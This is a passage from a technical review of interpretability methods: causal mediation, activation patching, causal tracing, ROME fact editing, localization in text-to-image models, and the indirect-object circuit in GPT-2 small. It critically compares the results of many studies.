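| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225 |

The effect mostly grows with model size on the two pronoun datasets but shows no steady trend on the professions. The pronoun figures leave out prompts with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. For GPT-2 small, this filter kept 87 of 160 WinoBias prompts and roughly doubled the average effect, from 0.115 to 0.249. The growth with model size also appears without the filter.

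### Why direct and indirect effects nearly added up

Vig and colleagues were surprised that the direct and indirect effects of attention heads on WinoBias nearly added up to the total effect. This can happen only if the interaction is close to zero. When they plotted the pure and total indirect effects against each other for every head and prompt, the fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00, with an R² of 0.78.

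Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to the one-word change. Swapping "she" for "he" only slightly changes the head's output and the rest of the residual stream. The interaction depends on the product of these two changes, so it shrinks faster than the indirect effect as they get smaller.

The choice of measure probably also contributed to the near-additivity on WinoBias. Suppose a head and the rest of the model contribute equally to the logit difference and don't interact on that scale. On the ratio scale, their contributions multiply. For a total effect of 0.25, the WinoBias average for GPT-2 small, each would multiply the ratio by 1.118. Their separate effects would add up to 0.118 + 0.118 = 0.236, leaving an interaction of 0.014, or 6 per cent of the total. For the nurse prompt, each would multiply the ratio by 9.67. The separate effects would be 8.67 each and the interaction about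 75, or 81 per cent of the total. Near-additivity on WinoBias is therefore no reason to expect it on the profession prompts.

The same arithmetic also applies to their finding that neurons work in synergy. In GPT-2 small, the effects of changing neurons one at a time summed to 4.0, while the effect of changing them all together was 112.3. But if 100 neurons each raised the ratio by 4 per cent, their separate effects would also sum to 4.0, and together they would multiply the ratio by about 50 without any interaction in the logit difference. Some of the apparent synergy must therefore come from measuring effects with a ratio.

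In 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small on the gender-bias task by each of the two indirect effects. The rank correlation was 0.603, compared with 0.996 on a task where the prompts differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural. The lower correlation can coexist with a slope of 1.04 because heads with large effects dominate a fitted line, while a rank correlation counts all heads equally, and a small interaction can easily reorder heads whose effects are close to zero. Near-additivity is therefore better evidence about the few strongest heads than about the order of the rest. The inputs may also have differed by more than a pronoun, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't specify which of the three datasets they used.

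### The same question about pictures

Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, applied causal mediation analysis to GLIP, a vision-language model that detects objects. GLIP receives a picture and a list of categories, such as "handbag" and "skateboard", and finds the objects that match. It has an image encoder, a text encoder and a fusion encoder that passes information between the image and text streams.

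Their measure of bias uses false positives, cases where the model detects an object that isn't there. For each category, they took the absolute difference between the false-positive rates in pictures of men and in pictures of women, then added up these differences. The total for GLIP was 1.434 on MS-COCO, with 66 categories, and 0.763 on PASCAL-Sentence, with 20. GLIP more often falsely detected furniture and pets in pictures of women, and vehicles in pictures of men.

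Chance differences between pictures make a sum of absolute gaps greater than zero even without bias. When Weng and colleagues randomly split pictures of a single gender into two halves, the score was 0.28 to 0.36 on COCO and 0.34 to 0.38 on PASCAL. Chance could therefore account for much of the PASCAL score, although the halves somewhat exaggerate the effect of chance because they contain fewer pictures.

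They altered the input in two ways, by masking the pixels that showed the person in the picture and by replacing "man" or "woman" with "person" in the text. The table also includes their two attempts to reduce the bias.

| | Bias on COCO | Reduction | Bias on PASCAL | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GLIP | 1.434 | | 0.763 | |
| Person masked in the picture | 0.967 | 32.6% | 0.664 | 13.0% |
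| Gender words replaced in the text | 1.212 | 15.5% | 0.720 | 5.6% |
| Mitigation in the image encoder | 1.118 | 22.0% | 0.694 | 9.0% |
| Mitigation in the text encoder | 1.322 | 7.8% | 0.754 | 1.2% |

Weng and colleagues conclude from the second and third rows that image features contribute about twice as much to the bias as text features. Those rows give the total effects of changing an input, not effects through a mediator. For the mediation analysis, they set the attention heads in an encoder to their values from the altered input, starting with the first layer and adding one layer at a time. The heads of the image encoder reproduced about 53 per cent of the effect of masking.

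The indirect effects don't support their further conclusion that the image encoder matters more than the fusion encoder. On COCO, the fusion encoder's heads reduced the bias by 0.260 when they took their values from the masked picture. That is 56 per cent of the effect of masking, about the same as for the image encoder. The two figures can't be added, because information from the picture passes through one encoder and then the other.

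To reduce the bias, the system used a face detector to find each face and a gender classifier to label its apparent gender. It then pasted in a stock face of the other gender and averaged the image features of the two versions. The text method averaged the features of the original prompt and a version with the gender words swapped. The image method reduced accuracy only slightly, with average precision, a standard score for object detection, falling from 46.6 to 46.2 on COCO. The results show that editing image features can reduce this bias score, whichever encoder is the main mediator.

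### What else changes with the person

Replacing "she" with "he" leaves every other word in place, although replacing "nurse" with "man" also removes the profession. Masking a person in an image removes their gender along with their clothes, posture and presence, which could lower the bias score for reasons unrelated to gender. If GLIP wrongly detected handbags in 10 per cent of pictures of women and 6 per cent of pictures of men, and masking people halved both rates, the gap would fall from 4 points to 2. This would count as a 50 per cent reduction in bias, although the ratio between the two rates would be unchanged.

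Masking also leaves the surroundings visible, and these differ between pictures of men and of women. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, trained classifiers to predict the gender label of COCO pictures without using the image of the person. The classifiers were right 76 per cent of the time from a list of the objects present and 61 per cent from the background, where chance is 50 per cent. Some of the bias that remained after masking may therefore be a response to surroundings such as kitchens and streets.

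Hirota and colleagues also tested how much such features affect measured bias. They asked vision-language models questions such as "Is this person selfish?" and compared how often the models answered "yes" for men and for women. Blacking out 10 per cent of the objects or slightly blurring the background changed the gap between the two rates by up to 175 per cent. The most extreme changes partly reflect small initial gaps, but for one model, LLaVA-OneVision, blacking out 10 per cent of the objects still changed the gap by 20 per cent on average.

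It isn't clear whether some features of a picture, such as the color of a person's clothes, should count as part of the person's gender. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, generated pictures of workers whose gender was not visible and measured whether the image tokens lay closer to male or to female words. Changing the clothes from blue to pink made the tokens much less male. This shows what the tokens encode, but not whether the model uses that information. A researcher who wants to change only the gender of a person in a picture has to decide whether to change the clothes too.

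### "Image" or "text"?

In GLIP, the text was unlikely to contribute more to the bias than the images. The bias score compares pictures of men with pictures of women, but the text prompt is the same list of categories for both. Only the picture indicates the person's gender, so the text can at most affect how the model responds. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple prompt probably reduced the text's contribution.

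Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, instead kept the picture fixed and swapped the gender word in questions of the form "Is there a female nurse in the photo?" This time the language layers were the most sensitive. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the last language layer accounted for 65 per cent of the total effect on one set of photographs, compared with 34 to 35 per cent for the vision layers. On COCO the gap was much smaller, with 28 per cent for the last language layer and about 24 per cent for the vision layers.

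The vision figures are suspicious, however. LLaVA's vision encoder receives only the picture, so its states should be identical for both questions, and copying them between runs should change nothing. The 34 per cent effect suggests that the procedure altered something besides the gender word. If so, the procedure may have inflated the language figures too.

The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. But each attributed more of the effect to the side, image or text, where it made its main change, which would be expected even if both had studied the same model. The finding that image features cause a third of the bias is specific to masking people in COCO pictures. Comparing image and text within one model would require changes of similar scope to both, such as swapping one word and using a pair of pictures that differ only in the person's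 gender.

Even a sound attribution may not show where to intervene. Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce bias at six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and compared the results with each layer's indirect effect. The correlation was only 0.33, which is hardly distinguishable from zero with six layers. Intervening on the layer with the second-largest indirect effect barely changed the bias, while intervening on the vision layers, which had smaller indirect effects, changed it greatly.

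## Locating stored facts and picture styles, and editing them

Zhao and colleagues compared indirect effects with the results of intervening at only six layers. Research on factual recall has tested the same link between locating and editing on hundreds of facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the internal states that lead GPT-2 XL to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and used the result to decide where to edit such facts.

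### Tracing a fact

Meng and colleagues' method, causal tracing, is activation patching with noise as the corruption. They added random noise, with three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (such as "The Space Needle"). They then restored the clean state at one token and layer at a time and measured the gain in the probability of the right answer, which is that state's pure indirect effect. They averaged this effect over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, with ten noise samples for each. The noise has to be strong because, when its standard deviation only equaled that of the embeddings, the clean and corrupted runs differed too little to show what any one state contributed.

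On average, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect. This large effect so long before the answer was the new finding. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them.

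Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention block had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten adjacent layers at once. At the last subject token, restoring MLPs this way recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention blocks recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

They also measured a path-specific effect by restoring a state at the subject while holding the later MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. This kept the clean information from passing through those MLPs. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, but states in higher layers kept most of theirs. The MLPs in between therefore seem essential to the effect of the lower states. Holding the attention blocks to their corrupted outputs produced no such pattern.

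From these results they proposed that middle-layer MLPs recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) showed a similar pattern, though not for every fact. For example, in a prompt about the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the important token was "Mitsubishi", and the subject's last token, "Electric", hardly mattered.

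### An edit built on the trace

To test the proposal, Meng and colleagues developed rank-one model editing (ROME), which edits one stored fact by changing one matrix. An MLP consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. ROME treats the second matrix, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key vector k represents the subject, and the value vector v represents the information the model retrieves about that subject.

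The key k* for a subject is the average input to W at the subject's last token, over several short texts that end with the subject. An optimiser then finds a value v* that makes the model give the new answer. The last step replaces W with the matrix that maps k* to v* and changes the outputs for other keys as little as possible:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

Here C, estimated from Wikipedia, describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k* cancels the denominator and leaves exactly v*. The factor C⁻¹ keeps the change small along directions in which other keys tend to have large components.

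Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each meant to insert a false statement such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". The table gives three percentages: how often the edited model rated the new answer more likely than the old one on the original prompt, how often it did so on rephrased prompts, and how often it kept the old answer for similar subjects.

| | Original prompt | Rephrased prompts | Similar subjects unchanged |
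|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The researchers repeated the edit at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, and generalized best to rephrased prompts at layer 18. The trace had peaked in the same region, which they took as confirmation that the facts were stored there. However, both results were averages over many facts.

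### Does the trace predict where to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, from the first to the last of 28. Their tracing effect was the share of the lost probability that a five-layer MLP window restored, taking the highest value at any token. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability p of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

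edit success = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before).

Causal tracing was a poor guide to where to edit facts in GPT-J, because facts with large tracing effects at a layer were generally no easier to change there. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that researchers normally edit.

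In regressions predicting edit success, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8 per cent.

These figures make the contrast look larger than it is. ROME's average success was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so there were few failures for a trace to predict. Much of the 94.7 per cent probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest.

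Other tests by Hase and colleagues are less open to this objection. They used four editing methods, including two forms of fine-tuning with limited weight changes, on five kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average across these combinations. That left more variance for the tracing effect to explain, but the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added only about 3 points even when they trained the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is the task closest to causal tracing. The main result also held for rephrased prompts, for GPT-2 XL, and when they located facts by setting states to zero instead of restoring them.

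This refutes the assumption that a fact is easiest to change at the layer where its own trace is strongest. It also weakens the case for using edits to confirm where a fact is stored. If an edit succeeds at nearly every layer, its success at the traced layer is little evidence that the fact is stored there.

Causal tracing may still correctly show how information moves through the model. Restoring a state tests whether that state can bring back the answer after noise is added to the subject. An edit changes weights so that the model gives a different answer to a clean prompt, and it can do this by outweighing what other layers add to the residual stream. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some of them happen to do so, which is close to the original conjecture that the middle MLPs are interchangeable. They also credit causal tracing with pointing to the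 last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

In practice, a researcher editing a model has to try the edit at several layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) did this for Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. It applied ROME to three matrices across the layers, partly because of the result from GPT-J.

### Noise, swapped words and layer windows

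The location found also depends on how the researcher runs the trace. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject, measured the probability of the answer, and restored ten layers at a time. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* varied each of these choices.

The alternative to noise was to swap the subject for a similar one with the same number of tokens, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". With 145 such pairs and a five-layer window, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, while swapping produced hardly any. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. On some arithmetic prompts in GPT-J, however, swapping produced more concentrated effects than noise did.

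Part of the difference may come from how the subject is altered. Swapping one landmark for another preserves the information that the subject is a landmark, while strong noise can remove that information along with the landmark's identity. A trace made with noise may therefore include the states that encode what kind of thing the subject is.

Noise can also disrupt how the model normally works. In the task where GPT-2 small chooses between two names, certain attention heads copy the right name to the end. On clean prompts, these heads gave that name 0.58 of their attention on average. After a swap, they attended just as strongly to the other name, which was now the right one. After noise, they divided their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally steer these copying heads recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (1.04) but only about half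 after noise (0.49). Tracing with noise can therefore understate a real mediator's effect as well as exaggerate it.

The table shows how much the choice between probability and logit difference affected the apparent importance of the last subject token. Each value is the summed effect of MLPs at that token divided by their summed effect at the middle subject tokens.

| | Probability | Logit difference |
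|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noisy subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and logit differences, the middle subject tokens mattered more than the last one. The emphasis on the last subject token is therefore partly a result of measuring effects by probability.

Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In the two-names task, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 after the swap, so patching could not lower it by more than 0.03, roughly the size of effect needed to count as a detection. One head known to oppose the right answer was therefore missed, although it was detected when effects were measured by logit difference.

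Restoring MLPs one at a time gave only a weak peak, at layer 15. Restoring windows of 3, 5 or 10 MLPs together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of their separate effects, which shows that the layers interact. They may jointly compute something that none of them can compute alone, or restoring them together may keep out corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them. In either case, the effect should be attributed to the whole window rather than to the layer at its centre.

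*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* recommends swapping words where possible, measuring logit differences, and trying single layers before windows. Hase and colleagues followed none of this advice in the traces that failed to predict edit success in GPT-J. They checked other window sizes but list no check with swapped subjects, so a trace that follows the advice might predict edit success somewhat better than theirs did.

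### States that no ordinary input produces

Swapping words keeps both inputs ordinary, but the patched run can still contain unusual states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a state has two coordinates and the ordinary states fill a disc of radius r centred on zero. A researcher takes the first coordinate from the state (r, 0) and the second from (0, r). The result, (r, r), lies about 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. With enough pairs of states, combining coordinates this way also produces states outside almost any shape other than a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

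They also measured such shifts in real models for three common kinds of intervention. One adds the average difference between two classes of states, and another, distributed alignment search (DAS), swaps a learned subspace of the state.

An unusual state is harmless if its unusual part does not affect later layers. For example, if the next matrix W maps a vector v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v to the state h does not change the matrix's output. An unusual state undermines a claim about the model's mechanism if it activates a hidden pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive, as in the patching illusion described earlier.

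Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network in which three units add up to a score. A positive score means class A, and zero means class B. A researcher tries to turn two examples of class B into class A by adding the average difference between the classes.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, example 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, example 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
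| Class B, both examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, example 1, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, example 2, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds both times, but with example 1 it succeeds only through unit 3, which no ordinary example activates. A researcher who looked only at the network's answers would count this success as evidence about how the network recognises class A.

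Unusual activity can also change the answer in one context but not in another. Grant and colleagues added a third class and a context input to the example. When the context input was between 0.75 and 1, the patched network chose the third class, which the unpatched network would never do in that range. They therefore advise researchers to repeat an intervention in different contexts.

If an intervention on a direction works through a hidden pathway, it still shows that the direction can control the output. But it is misleading as evidence that the model ordinarily uses that direction.

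Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell the harmful cases from the harmless ones. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built a test by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to check which successful interventions had depended on them.

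Distance from ordinary states did not work as a warning sign for wrong-mechanism successes. On a pronoun task, two standard distance measures scored only 0.21 to 0.46 at separating them from genuine successes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to ordinary states. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often requires a larger one.

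Their alternative reruns the intervention while keeping each later MLP neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. This method scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed neurons outside their normal ranges. It scored much lower, 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models, when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

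In unmodified models, whole-state patches between matched prompts never depended on out-of-range activity, and the other standard interventions did so in at most 0.8 per cent of successes. This is some reassurance about copying whole states between similar inputs, but little about noisy inputs, which Liu and Chen did not use here. The check for out-of-range activity covered only MLP neurons at the last token, and in models with planted pathways it detected at most 2.6 per cent of the cases that stayed within normal ranges.

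Interventions designed by an optimiser seem riskier. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible planted pathways, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. They also tested unmodified Qwen2.5-7B on a task about singular and plural verbs, barring DAS from the direction it had originally found and from the main direction of variation. Of its 154 remaining successes, 49 relied on out-of-range activity. This model had no planted pathway to switch off, so they could not confirm that those 49 used the wrong mechanism.

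### Tracing a style in Stable Diffusion

*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapted causal tracing to an early version of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. The model's CLIP text encoder turns the caption into a vector for each token. A second network, the UNet, starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture remains. Its cross-attention layers read the caption vectors at every step.

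The procedure is much like the one for facts. For the prompt "A bicycle in the style of Van Gogh", the researcher adds noise to the embedding of "Van Gogh" and then restores one layer. If the layer is in the UNet, the researcher has to restore it at every denoising step, because the network runs again each time. Basu and colleagues studied objects, styles, colours and actions. They left out viewpoints and numbers of objects because the unaltered model often got these wrong.

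A picture has no single right token whose probability could serve as the outcome, so the researchers used the CLIP-score, the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the caption. A layer's effect is, in principle, the difference in CLIP-score between the restored and the corrupted picture. For a given caption, the corrupted picture is the same whichever layer they restore, so they ranked layers by the restored picture's score alone.

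Basu and colleagues also needed a threshold for calling a layer causal. For ten captions per attribute, people judged whether each restored picture matched its caption. The researchers then calculated the average CLIP-score of each layer that passed for all ten captions, and used the lowest average as the threshold for the full set of captions.

This measure is coarser than a logit difference. It scores the picture against the whole caption, so a picture of a bicycle in the wrong style still scores points for showing a bicycle. A threshold also reduces a range of effects to a yes or no, so "one causal state" means that only one state passed the threshold, and the others may still have had some effect.

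In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject, restored any attribute, and it restored all four (objects, styles, colours and actions). In the UNet, many layers restored attributes, and the layers differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer restored only styles, while a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored only actions. Several of the UNet layers that restored an attribute were not cross-attention layers, even though the caption enters the UNet through those.

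The encoder's design may explain the position of the single state. Each token can attend only to earlier tokens, and the UNet uses the final vectors of all of them. Restoring the subject in the first layer lets the clean information reach every later token, whereas restoring it near the last layer repairs only one of the vectors the UNet uses.

Basu and colleagues then edited that layer. Their method changes its output matrix W so that the vector kᵢ for an unwanted concept gives the output vᵢ of a replacement, while W stays close to the original matrix W′:

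minimise Σ‖Wkᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ‖W − W′‖².

An edit takes less than a second because a formula gives the solution directly. Editing the first self-attention layer removed artists' styles and particular objects, but the same edit in any of the other 11 self-attention layers did not. Editing the first layer could also update facts. After an edit for the caption "President of the United States", the pictures' similarity to Donald Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and their similarity to Joe Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

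Here the trace did identify the right layer to edit, unlike in GPT-J. But this comparison differs from the one by Hase and colleagues, who tested whether a trace could predict differences between facts. In the text encoder, the trace gave the same location for every attribute, so it predicted no differences between concepts.

### Other image generators

The single causal state does not appear in every model. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) found it again in Stable Diffusion 2.1 but not in two newer systems, SD-XL and DeepFloyd. Only about 5 per cent of the layers in SD-XL's UNet were causal, and DeepFloyd's UNet had no strong causal layer.

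They propose that the single state arises only when a CLIP text encoder works alone. SD-XL combines two text encoders, CLIP and OpenCLIP, while DeepFloyd uses T5, a language model in which each token can attend to the tokens on both sides. The explanation is plausible for both. In SD-XL, restoring a state in one encoder leaves the other corrupted, and in T5, information about the subject can spread to words before it as well as after it. But the models also differ in size and training, and the study did not test changing the encoder while keeping the rest of a model fixed.

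The replacement method, LocoGen, uses neither noise nor restoration. It generates a picture from one caption, such as "A house in the style of Van Gogh", but gives a few adjacent cross-attention layers a caption that leaves out the artist. If the style disappears, those layers control it. LocoGen tests a block of a given size at every position and looks for the smallest block that changes the CLIP-score enough.

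In the terms defined earlier, LocoGen measures a total indirect effect, although Basu and colleagues say it measures direct effects, unlike causal tracing. The mediator is the information that the chosen layers receive from the caption, and it takes its altered value while the other layers keep the original caption. Causal tracing restores information while LocoGen removes it, so the two methods could give different results even within one model, for example if several layers can each supply the style.

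LocoGen found small blocks in every model they tested.

| Model | Text encoder | Single causal state in the encoder? | First layer of the controlling block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | yes | style 8, objects 6, facts 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | CLIP | yes | style 8, objects 8, facts 7 |
| SD-XL | CLIP and OpenCLIP | no | style 45, objects 15, facts 45 |
| DeepFloyd | T5 | no | depends on the caption |

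The blocks contained two or three layers in the first two models and three to five of the 70 cross-attention layers in SD-XL. OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures from another generator, had the same locations as Stable Diffusion 1.5. This suggests that the locations depend more on the architecture and original training than on fine-tuning. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures made with and without the second caption, and confirmed the intended change in 93 per cent of their judgements.

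Some artists' styles could be traced to a small set of neurons within the controlling layers. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, switching off 50 to 100 of the 1,280 neurons in those layers was enough to remove such a style. Switching off more removed more of the style but also made the pictures worse, probably because the same neurons contribute to other features.

To make permanent changes, Basu and colleagues edited the matrices through which the controlling layers receive the caption. The edits worked in both Stable Diffusion models, OpenJourney and SD-XL, though they removed less of an artist's style in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-XL than in the other two. All four models were public by 2024. The controlling layers' locations differ enough between them that a newer generator would need its own search.

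The edits failed in DeepFloyd, even though LocoGen had found layers that controlled the image for each caption. The block of layers began at layer 6 for "The British Monarch" and at layer 12 for "The President of the United States". Basu and colleagues attribute the failure to T5, where the last token of the subject is not the only one that carries essential information about it. Their edit changes how the layers read that last token. LocoGen had replaced the whole caption in those layers, so its success did not show which tokens an edit would have to cover.

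## Indirect-object identification in GPT-2, backup heads and interactions

Causal tracing searches for the states that most affect an answer. It is harder to find every component that helps produce the answer and work out what each one does. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit in GPT-2 small, which is a set of components that carry out a task together. A typical prompt for the task is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject.

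GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56, across 100,000 sentences built from templates with random names, places and objects. The corrupted sentences follow the same templates but contain three unrelated names, so no name occurs twice.

### Twenty-six attention heads

A model can solve the task by listing the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. The circuit roughly follows this procedure, using 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 of layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

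| Group | Heads | Active at | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | the word after the first "John" | copy information about "John" from the word before |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and mark the name as repeated |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | the second "John" | attend to the word after the first "John", which also marks the repetition |
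| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | the last word | bring this mark to the end and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | the last word | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | the last word | attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | the last word | raise the right name's logit once the name movers are gone |

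The S-inhibition heads could steer attention away from "John" by its position or by the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by patching these heads from sentences in which the signals were reversed or random. The logit difference was close to 2.31P + 0.99T, where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name signal. The position signal therefore had the larger effect. With both signals reversed, the logit difference was −3.16, so the logit for "John" was higher by almost as much as the logit for "Mary" had been before patching.

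Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that would make the model fail. If the model relies on which name is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence repeated "John". They concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

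### Path patching

Patching a head in the usual way also changes the input to every later head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate a head's direct influence from its influence through other heads. This method patches only the connections from a sender to a chosen receiver.

1. Run the model on the original and the corrupted sentence, and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give the sender its corrupted output and hold every other head at its original output. The MLPs run as usual.
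3. Save what the receiver gets in this run. It can differ from the original only because of the sender, and only through the residual stream and the MLPs.
4. Run the original sentence once more with this saved input at the receiver, and let everything after it run as usual. The fall in logit difference is the effect of the path.

This is a form of removing, because it puts corrupted information into a clean run.

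Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer. With the final residual stream as the receiver, three heads (the name movers) had large positive effects and two had large negative ones. They then used the name movers' queries (the vectors that determine which positions a head attends to) as the receiver and found the S-inhibition heads. In two more rounds, they found the duplicate-token and induction heads and then the previous-token heads.

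The circuit leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first layer barely hurt performance, but removing all of them together made the model unable to do the task.

### Heads that matter only when others are gone

To check for copies of the name movers that they had missed, Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over corrupted sentences. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Path patching on the damaged model then showed that other heads supplied most of the logit difference. Wang and colleagues classed eight of these as backup name movers because they belonged to no other group and exceeded a threshold of 2 per cent, though they described the choice of eight as arbitrary. L10H7, one of the negative name movers, now raised the logit difference instead of lowering it.

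The standard test of a circuit, which removes everything outside it and compares the result with the full model, would not have exposed this gap. The 26 heads alone kept 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference, a shortfall of 0.46. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, even though it leaves out heads that change the answer.

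A stricter test, for completeness, removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checks whether the effects are similar. The circuit passed for random sets of heads and for whole groups. But a search for the sets that produce the largest discrepancies found some of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference, so the circuit lacks something the model can use. Lin and Liu criticise Wang and colleagues for not stating whether the circuit accounts for every causal pathway. Wang and colleagues did not list this as an assumption, but they tested it and reported the failure.

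### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

They used 1,209 factual prompts and compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct contribution is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the preferred answer with all later layers held fixed. The other measure is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt and later layers can respond. If later layers depend on this output, the fall should be larger than the direct contribution. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller. In one example, replacing the output of attention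 layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. In the middle layers, such increases made up for about 70 per cent of the reduction in the logit.

Some of this compensation occurs because later components had been cancelling part of the removed head's effect, not because another component takes over its work. Suppose an attention head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. McGrath and colleagues found many late MLPs that partly cancel earlier contributions in this way. The compensation followed the lost contribution most closely at layer 23 of 32, where almost all of it came from such MLPs.

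Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and highly variable. For the same head, it could range from negligible to more than the head's whole contribution, depending on the token.

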